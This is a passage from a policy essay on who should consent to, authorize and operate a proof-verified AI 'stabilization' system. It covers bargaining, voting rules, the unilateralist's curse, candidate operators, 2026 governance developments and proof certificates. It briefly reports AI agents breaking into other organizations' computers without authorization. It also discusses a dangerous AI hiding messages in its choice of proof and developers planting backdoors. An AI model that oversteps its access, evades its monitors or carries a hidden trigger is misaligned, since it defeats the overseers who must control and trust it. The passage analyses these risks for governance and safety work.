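The choice of disagreement point determines whether C can be bullied and whether C has any right to keep what it has. No formula can make that choice for the parties. Dalrymple's prototype was meant for matters like research funding, where losing a lottery is bearable. A government would be much less likely to accept a lottery over whether it kept its laboratories.

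### Signing, staying silent and being presumed to agree

John Locke's classic argument for consent, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), is that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. Few people have ever expressly agreed to be governed, but Locke held that anyone who owns land in a country, or merely travels on its roads, consents tacitly. David Hume objected in 1748 that this is like telling a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep that he accepts the captain's authority by staying, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

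The philosopher A. John Simmons shares Locke's view that authority requires consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he argues that silence counts as consent only if people know it will be taken that way, have a fair chance to object, and would not suffer too much for objecting. A committee chair who asks whether anybody objects to moving the next meeting can meet these conditions. A worldwide defence system could hardly meet them, because it would protect many people who had never heard of the negotiations, and nobody could move out of its reach. Arguing that a country accepts the system because it goes on living under its protection would repeat the mistake that Hume pointed out.

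Express consent is more demanding still. Dalrymple's plan asks the stakeholders directly by having them vote on deployment, but a weighted majority can approve it even if C votes no. The solver shows only that C has a reason to agree. In the bargain without threats, C gets 5 from policy 2 and 3 from refusing, so a rational C would say yes.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made the best-known use of a hypothetical agreement. He asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own class, talents or beliefs, and so could not tailor the rules to suit themselves. Ronald Dworkin replied in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, an owner would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning what it was worth. That does not entitle the buyer to have it for $100 on Wednesday, when the owner knows its value. Dworkin thought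 hypothetical agreements were useful only for drawing attention to some other argument that the terms are fair.

Ammann appeals to this kind of agreement when she hopes for specifications that affected publics would endorse after reflection. Such an agreement is a good test of what a specification should contain, which is close to how Rawls uses the idea, but it gives no one the authority to enforce the specification. Ammann seems to see this, because she also wants the institutions that use verified systems to have the legitimacy and accountability to act on them.

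### Being helped and being asked

Simmons distinguishes justification from legitimacy most clearly in his 1999 essay *Justification and Legitimacy*. An institution is justified if it does enough good to be worth having. It is legitimate in relation to a particular person only if it has a right to rule that person, which Simmons thinks requires consent. Similarly, a neighbour who mends your roof while you are away has done you a favour, but that doesn't give him the right to enter your house later and replace the boiler.

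Dalrymple has suggested a protection that would help C in this way without its agreement. In his replies to the 2022 draft, he wanted the specification to prevent catastrophes and also ensure a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to have at least their previous standard of living. If C's fall from 3 to 2 meant a lower standard of living, policy 1 would fail this test even if A and B bargained alone. C would be much safer but would still have had no part in the decision.

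Supporters of the plan can argue that consent is the wrong test. The police do not need a drunk driver's permission to stop him. Rawls thought that people have a natural duty to support just institutions that apply to them, whether or not they have agreed to anything. On this view, a fair system that prevents catastrophe may bind a country that refused to sign.

The comparison with the driver works for a government that is about to build something plainly dangerous, but then the danger to others is the justification and the bargain adds nothing to it. The comparison doesn't work for C, which has no AI laboratory and endangers nobody. Rawls's duty depends on which institutions "apply" to a person, and Simmons attacked that condition by imagining an institute that does good work on behalf of philosophers and then demands dues from all of them. Even if the institute is perfectly just, it can't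 gain a claim on philosophers by announcing that they are covered. A coalition that declares its rules worldwide would have the same difficulty, though its supporters could reply that an AI catastrophe, unlike unpaid dues, would kill the people who had stayed out.

### When the status quo is itself a threat

Consent given under duress is not usually binding. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one side obtained it by unlawfully threatening or using force. A threat to destroy C's data centres would probably fall under that rule. It is less clear whether cutting off C's chip supply would, because the article does not mention economic pressure. A solver that rejected only treaties made under threat of force would still let A and B make C's fallback much worse.

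C may be under pressure even if nobody has threatened it. Robert Nozick argued in his essay *Coercion* (1969) that whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what would otherwise happen, and that "otherwise" can be understood in two ways. If a master who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating in return for a favour, the proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the master ought to do, which is never to beat him.

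The race to build AI could put C in a similar position. If C would have a utility of 6 without a race, but A and B are racing and C sees a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth 0, its status quo is 0.5 × 6 = 3, the figure in the table. Policy 2 raises C to 5, which is better than the status quo but worse than the 6 it would have had if A and B had stopped. The two governments are asking C to accept this worse result in exchange for removing a danger they created. If the baseline were 6, neither policy would be acceptable to C, and A and B would have to offer it more.

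Dalrymple's review process compares a proposed policy with "the status-quo trajectory of the world", which is the race. The worse the race looks, the easier it is for any policy to count as an improvement. Each racing government may be unable to stop the other and may be racing only because it fears what would happen if it lost. That might excuse either of them for continuing, but it is a poor reason to make C bear the burden of ending the race. C could fairly ask for a disagreement point based on what it would have had without the race, though A and B could fairly reply that nobody knows what that would have been.

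### Who counts, and for how much

The example has three parties by assumption, but a real coalition would have to decide who the stakeholders are and whether they include future generations. Kolly and Segerie also asked who would represent each stakeholder, how much weight it would have, and how to evaluate its gains and losses in each scenario. Dalrymple's proposals for citizens' assemblies and elected representatives answer part of this. People not yet born cannot refuse anything, so someone living would have to choose the numbers that represent them.

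The most inclusive answer comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone affected as a stakeholder, often including the general public. Where the public lacks technical knowledge, advocacy groups or regulators could represent it. They also want people to decide together whether to build a system before discussing its design. In Dalrymple's plan, the bargaining comes after a coalition has formed to build one, and a stakeholder that wants no such system would need enough allies to block it at the end.

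Including every party leaves open how much weight each one gets. A solver can weight the parties by raising each one's gain to a power. With C's fallback at 0, policy 1 won by 70 to 60 when all three parties had a weight of 1, but policy 2 wins by about 83 to 80 if C has a weight of 1.2. C might well receive that weight if the coalition weighted parties by population, and much less than 1 if it weighted them by computing power. Under Random Dictator, the outcome depends on the number of parties. If A split into two allied governments with the same wishes, the chance of policy 1 would rise from two in three to three in four, and C's expected payoff would fall to 2.75. Any rule that counts parties therefore gives them a reason to split.

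Other rules would change the result again. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that equal weighting, weighting by population and "max-min" (making the worst-off party as well off as possible) express different moral priorities. If the three governments' utilities were comparable, which the Nash solution doesn't require, adding them would favour policy 1 by 18 to 16, while max-min would favour policy 2, whose worst-off party gets 5 instead of 2. No threat to worsen C's fallback could change the max-min result. Because none of these rules is neutral, a coalition that chose one before admitting C would already have decided much of what C came to negotiate.

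Bachmann and colleagues would let people settle the weights democratically, for example through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Somebody would then have to choose the council and set its voting rules. At some point people have to accept a starting body that no earlier procedure chose. Countries sometimes do this at constitutional conventions, but usually when they already see themselves as one people or have no better option. Governments that distrust one another's AI projects have less reason to do it.

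### ARIA's work on collective consent

ARIA has funded research on these problems. In October 2024 Dalrymple's programme offered £3.4 million to two to six teams for up to 18 months, and planned a further £1 million for studying the effects on society. One task was to find bargaining methods for stakeholders whose goals and risk tolerance cannot be reconciled. Another was to elicit "societal risk curves", which show how often people will tolerate accidents of a given size and which regulators already use for nuclear plants and aircraft. ARIA then chose six teams, including one led by Markus Brill on combining people's safety preferences and one led by Aviv Ovadya on writing AI specifications through public deliberation.

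Brill and his collaborators have since published a theory of what they call collective consent. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) asked which options a society should accept when its members disagree. Each voter scores every option and marks the ones she finds acceptable. The procedure may accept any number of options, or none, and someone else makes the final choice among the accepted ones.

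They wanted to exclude options with too little support, options that harm a united minority disproportionately, and options that are clearly worse than an available alternative. A simple majority threshold excludes options with too little support but doesn't protect minorities. A proportional veto protects a united minority, since a fifth of the voters can block the fifth of the options they like least if they all disapprove of them. But an option that almost nobody wants may survive the veto because its opponents are scattered.

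Their preferred compromise compares the number of objectors with the number of voters who approve of the option, rather than with the total number of voters. A united group of s among n voters can block at least s/(n − s) of the options. Out of 100 voters, 20 can block a quarter of the options, slightly more than their 20% share, and 40 can block two-thirds. An option needs the approval of at least half the voters to pass.

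Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five collections of data. One contained 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question, and another contained 60 simulated choices among 100 kidney patients, based on the priorities of 301 people. The majority threshold accepted an option that a minority was entitled to block in 50 of the 319 cases and 37 of the 60. The proportional veto accepted an option that fewer than half the voters approved of in 52 of the 319 cases and all 60 of the simulated choices. The compromise made neither mistake in any of the five collections.

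Under the same rule, the three governments have one vote each, and the status quo is a third option. A and B approve of policy 1 and C objects, so C's blocking power is 1/2. Policy 1 is C's worst option, so it is in the bottom third of C's list. Since 1/2 is more than 1/3, C can block it alone. After A and B have reduced C's fallback to 0, the status quo becomes C's worst option, and policy 1 is in the bottom two-thirds of C's list. Since 1/2 is less than 2/3, C can no longer block policy 1, and it passes. So even a rule designed to protect minorities fails to do so if somebody can threaten the minority before the vote.

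The theory also assumes that voters report their preferences honestly, which a government negotiating over its security might not do. Dong and colleagues use "consent" in a thin sense. They contrast their subject with the older idea of consent as something an individual gives, and note that readers can read it as "approval" without misunderstanding the paper. A minority with a veto is better off than one without, but once its veto has run out, it is still subject to a decision it rejected.

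### Experiments with AI-assisted deliberation

People often do not know what they want from a complicated policy until they have talked about it, so the quality of the discussion affects the preferences that any solver receives. The best-known experiment with AI-mediated discussion is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. It reads the opinions of a group's members, writes a statement that the group might endorse, and revises it in response to their criticisms.

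In a large British study, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the statements won more approval after a round of criticism and that the groups became less divided. The findings also held in a demographically representative sample of the British public.

How the mediator weighted opinions matters just as much to consent. Its first drafts represented majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their size, but after processing the criticisms, it tended to give minority views more than their share. That might benefit a party like C. But no participant had chosen this weighting, and unlike a bargaining solver's weights, it was not written down. A government that lost out because of it could reasonably refuse to accept the result.

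Researchers have also used AI to help participants talk to one another directly. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), 711 people in the United States took part in 80 sessions, each with four three-minute rounds of group discussion. Some wrote unaided, while others received message suggestions from an AI. The researchers concluded that this help can make people less likely to separate into groups that already agree. That is useful for a negotiation, though a few minutes of discussion among strangers is very different from talks between rival states.

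AI that helps people form opinions can also push them towards particular ones, and an agreement that the AI had talked people into would be worth less as consent. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment that tried to limit this influence. It randomly assigned participants to watch an irrelevant video, reflect on a policy by themselves, or reflect with an AI that asked them to look up facts themselves when they wanted information. Participants then discussed the policy in writing in groups of three, each with at least one supporter and one opponent. Dalrymple's elicitors would need similar restraint, especially if the company that trained them also took part in the bargaining.

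How the losers react matters most for a deployment. Political scientists call their willingness to accept a result they voted against "losers' consent", and *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment about it. The researchers recruited a politically balanced group of Americans with work experience, and an AI interviewed them. A week later, the researchers invited them back to vote on proposals for improving workers' lives, together with newcomers whom the AI had not interviewed, for comparison. This comes closer than the other studies to C's situation, since some voters were bound to lose. However, they lost very little and were free to leave. A high rate of acceptance among these volunteers would therefore be weak evidence that a government would accept the result after the coalition switched off its data centre, since that government would lose much more and could not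 leave.

Deliberation is also hard to scale, because people have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, and few can spare the time. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes that people delegate deliberation to AI representatives, which could in principle negotiate on behalf of millions at once. This would help include everyone affected, but it would also make it easier to mistake a prediction of what somebody would accept for her acceptance, which was Dworkin's objection. A client can be bound by what her lawyer signs because she hired the lawyer and can dismiss him. An AI representative could bind a citizen of C in the same way, but only if she had appointed it herself. If a coalition supplied representatives to countries that stayed out of the talks, it would be negotiating with itself.

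## Who would authorize and operate the system

Even if every affected country chose its own representatives and they agreed on a policy, whoever operated the system might carry out a different one. Dalrymple wrote very little about who would operate it.

### Four powers

Controlling such a system involves approving its deployment, operating it day to day, reverting it (deleting the policy and going back to an earlier stage), and owning the hardware. An AI company has all four powers over a chatbot that runs on its own machines, but many companies rent their machines from a cloud provider, which then owns the hardware. A coalition could give each power to a different body, and how well a member could protect itself would depend on which powers it had a share in.

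In the 2022 draft, davidad assigned only the power of approval, which he gave to a weighted majority of the stakeholders. Changing the voting rule would also take a weighted majority, so whoever chose the original weights would start with an advantage. He did not say who would choose the weights, or whether the stakeholders could vote again while the policy was running. If the founding coalition chose a twenty-year term, the stakeholders might vote only once in that time.

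Software would do most of the work of operating the system, since Kolly and Segerie expected the top-level policy to deploy and monitor the narrow agents itself. People would still have to replace broken chips and respond to alarms, but neither account mentions who would employ them. There might be few of these workers, since Ammann hopes that ARIA's tools will let a small human team steer and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents. That would save money, but it would also leave fewer people who could refuse a bad order.

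Kolly and Segerie thought that reverting the policy would help with bugs more than with a misaligned system, but they did not say who could order it. If reverting required a vote, the system would keep running while the members argued. If the operator could revert the policy alone, the operator could also cancel a bargain it had come to dislike, and a country that had accepted the system in return for a share of the benefits would lose that share.

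Owning the hardware may be the most important power, and the 2022 draft does not mention it. The owner could switch the machines off, copy the system, or load a policy that nobody had approved. Only laws, promises or some technical lock would make the owner respect the vote. One safety measure that Kolly and Segerie list is to deploy several policies that have to agree with one another, as the triple computers in an aircraft do. This could become such a lock if each policy ran on a different member's machines, because no member could then act alone. Buterin's soft pause, which requires three signatures, relies on the same idea.

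Ammann treats the questions of who would authorize and operate the system as unsolved. She asks what institutions could keep such systems accountable and open to challenge once they are in use, and she worries that institutions adopting the technology might lose the checks people now have on them. ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027, so others will probably have to find most of the answers.

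### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) makes the best-known argument against leaving the decision to whoever is able to act. Suppose several well-meaning actors can each take a step that would affect everyone, and each judges alone whether it would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, it happens as soon as one of them wrongly thinks it is beneficial, so the most optimistic actor decides for all the others. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, did so because he thought a few would do little harm, and rabbits became a major pest there.

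In the mathematical version, each actor's estimate of the step's value is the true value V plus a random error. Let F(x) be the probability that the error is at most x. If V is negative, an actor wrongly estimates it as positive with probability p = 1 − F(−V). With N actors whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one makes this mistake is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The figures in the table below are for five actors who each misjudge the step with probability 0.2, whether it is harmful or beneficial. The first figure comes directly from the formula, and the others follow from the same assumptions.

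| Who must approve | Harmful step goes ahead | Beneficial step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 67% | 99.97% |
| At least three | 5.8% | 94% |
| At least four | 0.7% | 74% |
| All five | 0.03% | 33% |

Majority rule blocks most harmful steps and few beneficial ones. Unanimity lets through far fewer harmful steps but blocks two-thirds of the beneficial ones. If harmful and beneficial steps are equally likely, the best rule depends on how much worse it is to deploy wrongly than to miss a beneficial step. A simple majority is best until a wrongful deployment is four times as bad. Between four and 64 times, it is better to require four votes, and above that, all five.

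This matters for Yudkowsky's argument that failing to stop other people's AI is about as deadly as using a dangerous AI to stop them. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a majority of the five does better than any one of them deciding alone. A laboratory that accepted all his premises would still have a good reason to ask four others first, unless asking would take too long or the others were poor judges. Yudkowsky probably thinks the others are poor judges. If each of the five had a 60 per cent chance of failing to recognize a necessary step, a majority would approve it only 32 per cent of the time.

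Weighted voting can bring back the unilateralist's curse. If one member has three votes and the other four have one each, the large member needs only one ally, and the chance of approving a harmful step rises from 5.8 per cent with equal votes to 12 per cent. If the large member has more than half of all the votes, the chance is 20 per cent, because the others no longer affect the result. Weights based on computing power could easily have this effect, since a few countries and companies own most of the advanced chips.

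The assumption of independent errors matters most. Voters in Dalrymple's coalition would all see proofs from the same checker, based largely on the same world model. Suppose a shared mistake makes a harmful policy look good to all five voters 10 per cent of the time. Otherwise they err independently, and each voter's overall error rate is 20 per cent. A majority then approves the harmful policy 11 per cent of the time, and all five approve it 10 per cent of the time, instead of the 0.03 per cent expected if all their errors were independent. Under these conditions, extra signatures add very little safety. Dalrymple's provision for members to supply their own world models would help because their mistakes could then differ.

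Bostrom and colleagues also assume that every actor cares only about the common good, and that the value of an action doesn't depend on who takes it. Neither assumption is likely to be true of stabilization. A government might approve a policy because it would weaken a rival, and its allies might approve for the same reason, so their biases would not cancel out. The system might also be worth much less to the world if one army controlled it than if ten countries did.

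Actors who know about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it without voting. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people are wrong to think the curse affects collective action by all kinds of agents. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much more cautious a rational actor should be when the true values and the errors follow a standard normal distribution. With two actors, each should act only if its own estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. But each actor has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to be equally cautious. A laboratory in a secret race doesn't know how many rivals it has or how cautious they are.

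Another LessWrong essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, starts from a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support their advice to hold back. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won the vote if outsiders had taken part. The historical record is weak evidence about stabilization in any case, because a mistaken leak or heresy could not start a war between nuclear powers.

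### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among those able to take the step, partly because it is usually easy to tell who they are. They then give two reasons to include more people. The step may affect millions of others, almost all of them opposed, and it then seems wrong for two out of three capable actors to decide. Some actors may also be unable to take the step only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means, and excluding them would leave mostly voters who favor it.

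The second reason applies to verified AI. A government that stayed out of the AI race because it thought the race was reckless would have little strategic weight, and would have little or no say under Dalrymple's test of a good strategy in *AI Neorealism*. The governments that had raced would be left to judge whether the result was safe enough to use.

Fairness may also justify excluding some capable actors. In one of the paper's examples, four countries agree to accept the result of a vote on a geoengineering project, while a fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair for the fifth to influence the others without giving up anything itself. A coalition could use this argument to exclude a government that was secretly running its own project. The argument would also apply to a founding member that kept the hardware on its own territory and reserved the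 right to use it alone.

The power to stop the system has the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one member can block something, the most pessimistic member decides, as sometimes happens with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If five members can each switch off a sound system, and each independently has a 0.2 probability of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one will switch it off 67 per cent of the time. Requiring two members to agree reduces this to 26 per cent, and at the same error rate they would still stop a truly dangerous system 99 per cent of the time. Stopping would do little harm while the system was only building infrastructure, but it could be disastrous if the system was holding back a hostile AI. A coalition might therefore let any one member order a short pause but require several to delete the policy.

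### Candidates for operator

Five kinds of body could plausibly run the system. The speeds in this table are rough guesses about how long each would take to make an important decision.

| Operator | Speed | Accountable to | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Days | Shareholders, and regulators and courts at home | Its board, its home government and any cloud provider whose machines it rents |
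| One state | Days or weeks | Its voters and courts, if they are free and know about it | Its own legislature and courts |
| An alliance | Weeks or months | Member governments | In practice its leading member; others could withdraw |
| An international consortium | Months, but faster if one member manages it | A board of member states | The board, on matters reserved for it |
| A treaty body | Months, or never if members deadlock | The states that signed | Any member with a veto |

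A company could act fastest because it could approve and operate the system by itself, but a foreign government could hardly overrule it except by force, whether or not that was legal. If the company's home government took over the system, voters there might gain some control if the government did not keep the system secret, but foreigners would gain none. Bostrom and colleagues note that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws only moves the unilateralist's curse to the level of countries, since the country that most favours a step is the one most likely to allow it.

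An alliance gives several governments a say. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied states and companies to build frontier AI. The partners would begin with a pilot project and then decide, roughly every one to two years, whether to pay for each new computing cluster and training run. CERN has grown similarly, one particle accelerator at a time. A dissatisfied partner could stop contributing before it had committed everything. These decisions concern what to build, though, and a partner that objected to how the alliance was using a finished system might have to wait a year for the next one.

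Dalrymple preferred an international consortium. His 2023 roadmap called for talks to start in 2024 and for the AI laboratories to commit formally by 2028, a year before the consortium was due to begin. People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", but CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. A consortium whose system could disable a foreign data centre could hardly rule out military work, and publishing its results would be dangerous.

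Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, may be a better comparison. MacAskill (2026) proposed an "Intelsat for AGI" in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, but he called the note work in progress and did not plan to pursue the research further. In the edition of *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* published by his research organisation, Forethought, he explains that he wants the project to have a monopoly on developing AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Forethought says in its introduction to the series that the United States would run everything day to day and other countries would influence a fairly small number of decisions.

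A coalition could decide whether to deploy a verified system under a voting rule like Intelsat's early one. Under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, the American company Comsat managed the satellites and had about 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions also needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5 per cent, so Comsat could not make them alone, and the other members could not outvote it. Such a rule limits the dominant member without slowing routine work.

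Another Forethought study, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, recommends considering Intelsat but does not claim that it is clearly better than CERN or the Manhattan Project, or that countries should build AGI together at all. A country that disliked Intelsat could launch its own satellites without endangering anyone. But MacAskill's project would have a monopoly, so somebody would have to keep non-members from building AGI. Dividing power fairly inside the project would not give those countries a say in that.

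A treaty body could give more countries a say, but it would be better suited to approving a system than to running one. The United States and China, which would found the council in MIRI's draft agreement, might manage to agree on a policy every few months, but not to supervise the machines every hour. They could leave the daily work to a consortium and keep the power to approve or delete the policy. If several countries also held parts of the hardware, the consortium could not easily ignore those countries.

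Control by a voting coalition would probably be the easiest arrangement to defend to outsiders and the slowest to set up. A vote that takes a few weeks is manageable even if the leader's advantage lasts only six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated for an American lead over China. But negotiating the membership, the voting weights and the rules for reverting the system would take years, so a coalition would have to settle them before anyone had a system worth voting on. At that stage, its members would have less reason to hurry, and more reason to be fair because none of them would know who was going to be strongest.

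### Who is in control in 2026

None of these international bodies exists, and AI companies still decide for themselves how to use their most powerful systems. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The restriction was sensible, but OpenAI itself wrote the framework, judged the model and chose who could use it.

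Between July and September, developers also disclosed that their agents had got into other organizations' computers without authorization. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, links the breaches to stronger pressure from some federal agencies.

The companies' leaders have asked for more outside involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would help outsiders find out what a company was doing, but unless they could also stop it, the company would still decide what to deploy.

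On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The name is little guide to how capable the systems are, since Trump ordered officials that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the accord as a one-page document with four layers of protection. Each company will monitor its own models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results.

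The accord is voluntary and, according to Baker Botts, has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 (*US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, CNA, 2026).

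If the companies keep to the accord, their boards will know more about what their models are doing. But each company chooses its own auditor, and a committee of its own board makes the final decision. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company that deliberately used its AI to disable a competitor would break ordinary hacking laws, but it is not obvious that it would break the accord.

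Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that on 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to Crowell & Moring, the force will coordinate federal policy so that America "continues to lead the World", and will report on the risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is one of its vice chairs. Baker Botts says the force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, and that the FTC is investigating several of them.

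In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, described in the *National Law Review* article *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Such cases can punish a company after it has misused a system, but they do not require it to get permission first. Trump set up a procedure in June for officials to examine frontier models before release, but it is voluntary.

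An American company with a verified system that could stabilize the world would therefore have no clear procedure for getting it approved. The U.S. government could pressure the company, sue it, or try to take over the system. Other governments could ask Washington to intervene, but they would have no vote under any of these arrangements.

China is the government Washington would find hardest to ignore. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before travelling to Shenzhen that the dialogue would cover good practice in testing advanced models, human control, and a direct channel for warning each other of serious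 incidents.

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American system malfunctioned and attacked a Chinese laboratory, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. But nothing in Bessent's description would give either country a say in what the other deploys.

The US and Chinese presidents agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. It also quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A treaty body with power over American AI would be that kind of regulation, so a coalition seeking one would probably have to change Trump's mind or wait for a different president.

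## Whether proofs give outsiders reason to trust the enforcer

A government with no say over another country's AI system might still tolerate the system if it could check for itself what the system would do. With an ordinary AI system, it would have to rely on the developer's word or on tests, and tests are a poor safeguard against a dishonest developer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer could plant a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes the model misbehave, and that finding it could be as hard as breaking a cipher. Honest testing also misses a lot. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

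A rival could test a system for years without typing the trigger for a hidden backdoor. But a proof that covers every possible input also covers the trigger, even if nobody knows what it is. This is the best reason for a suspicious outsider to prefer a verified system to one that has only passed many tests.

### How a rival could check the proof

Finding the two numbers that multiply to make 8,051 takes some work by hand, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can check the answer with one multiplication, no matter who supplied it. A proof certificate works the same way. An AI might need a huge amount of computing power to find the proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. A rival government could write its own checker and run it on its own computers, so it would not have to trust the AI that found the proof or the government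 that owned the AI.

The certificate sets out, step by step, why the system satisfies the safety specification in the world model, and the checker accepts or rejects each step.

Dalrymple included a sample specification in his 2024 thesis. The probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. Let H(v, AI) mean that person v comes to harm when the AI acts, and H(v, nothing) that v comes to harm when it does nothing. The specification is then

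P(for some person v: H(v, AI) and not H(v, nothing)) < 10⁻⁴.

The world model leaves many things to chance, such as the weather and equipment failures. For each possible future drawn from the model, the formula compares what happens if the AI acts with what happens if it does nothing, keeping the chance events the same. The future counts against the AI if at least one person comes to harm in the first case but not in the second. Fewer than one future in 10,000 is allowed to count against it.

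Suppose, with invented numbers, that blackouts would kill somebody in 500 of every million possible futures if an electricity controller did nothing. If the controller acts, it prevents all those deaths but kills somebody else in 150 futures. It saves more people than it kills, but it still breaks the rule, which lets it kill somebody in at most 100 futures per million. Such a rule would reassure outside countries, because an enforcer bound by it could not justify harming their citizens by pointing to people it had saved elsewhere.

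The formula is less reassuring in other ways. It limits the probability of harm but not the number of victims, so killing everyone counts as no worse than killing one person. A system with a 1 in 11,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people would pass, even though the expected death toll would exceed 700,000. The formula also doesn't specify a time period. If a coalition renewed the system every week, and each week independently carried a risk at the limit, the chance of at least one harmful week in ten years would be about 5 per cent. Dalrymple meant the formula only as an illustration, and a real specification could set stricter limits for worse outcomes and longer periods.

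A coalition might also be unwilling to publish the proof. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Dalrymple said that there are many ways to write a proof of the same result, so a dangerous AI could hide messages in its choice among them. He would therefore check the proof inside the secured computing environment and release only the solution. If people did not trust the checker, he would send encrypted copies of the proof to five other computing clusters around the world, which would run different checkers and then destroy their copies. A rival that operated one of the five would have almost as much reason to trust the result as if it had the proof itself, but a country that operated none would have to trust those that did.

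The interviewer worried that only a few experts would understand the proofs and everyone else would have to trust those experts. Dalrymple replied that nobody would read the proofs. People would instead check whether the computer had proved the right theorem, which he thought was much easier. A rival could send its own auditors, if the coalition let them see everything.

### What the rival still has to believe

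If the certificate is valid, the rival knows that a particular mathematical object has a certain property. To feel safe, it must also believe that the world model is accurate, that "harmed" covers the things it fears, that the system now running is the one in the proof, and that the operator will not replace that system later.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, and the proof covers n steps, the system will satisfy its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The table shows how quickly this guarantee weakens if each step is a day.

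| Chance that the model is wrong on a given day | Over a week | Over 30 days | Over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 3.0% | 31% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.8% | 26% | 97% |

These are upper limits, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm. But even in the most favourable row, the chance that the model is wrong after 30 days is 30 times the 1 in 10,000 in the sample specification. A short mandate therefore makes the proof more believable, and it also makes the system easier to remove. The coalition would still have to recheck the model before each renewal, or the errors would keep adding up.

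The meaning of "harmed" may matter even more to a laboratory that expects to be a target. In a later edition of the thesis, Dalrymple gave "Injured" as his example of a term to define. Injury is easier to define than harm, but a system required only to avoid injuring people could still wreck an empty data centre. Two governments could check the same certificate and agree that it was valid, but disagree about whether it protected them. It therefore matters a great deal who writes the definition and who can change it.

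The 2024 programme promised little about whether the running system would be the one described in the proof. Dalrymple listed a tool for turning a verified neural network into a program that carries out the same mathematics, but only as a "stretch goal". Two years later Ammann included this problem among the programme's open questions, writing that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them.

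### What the seL4 proof assumes

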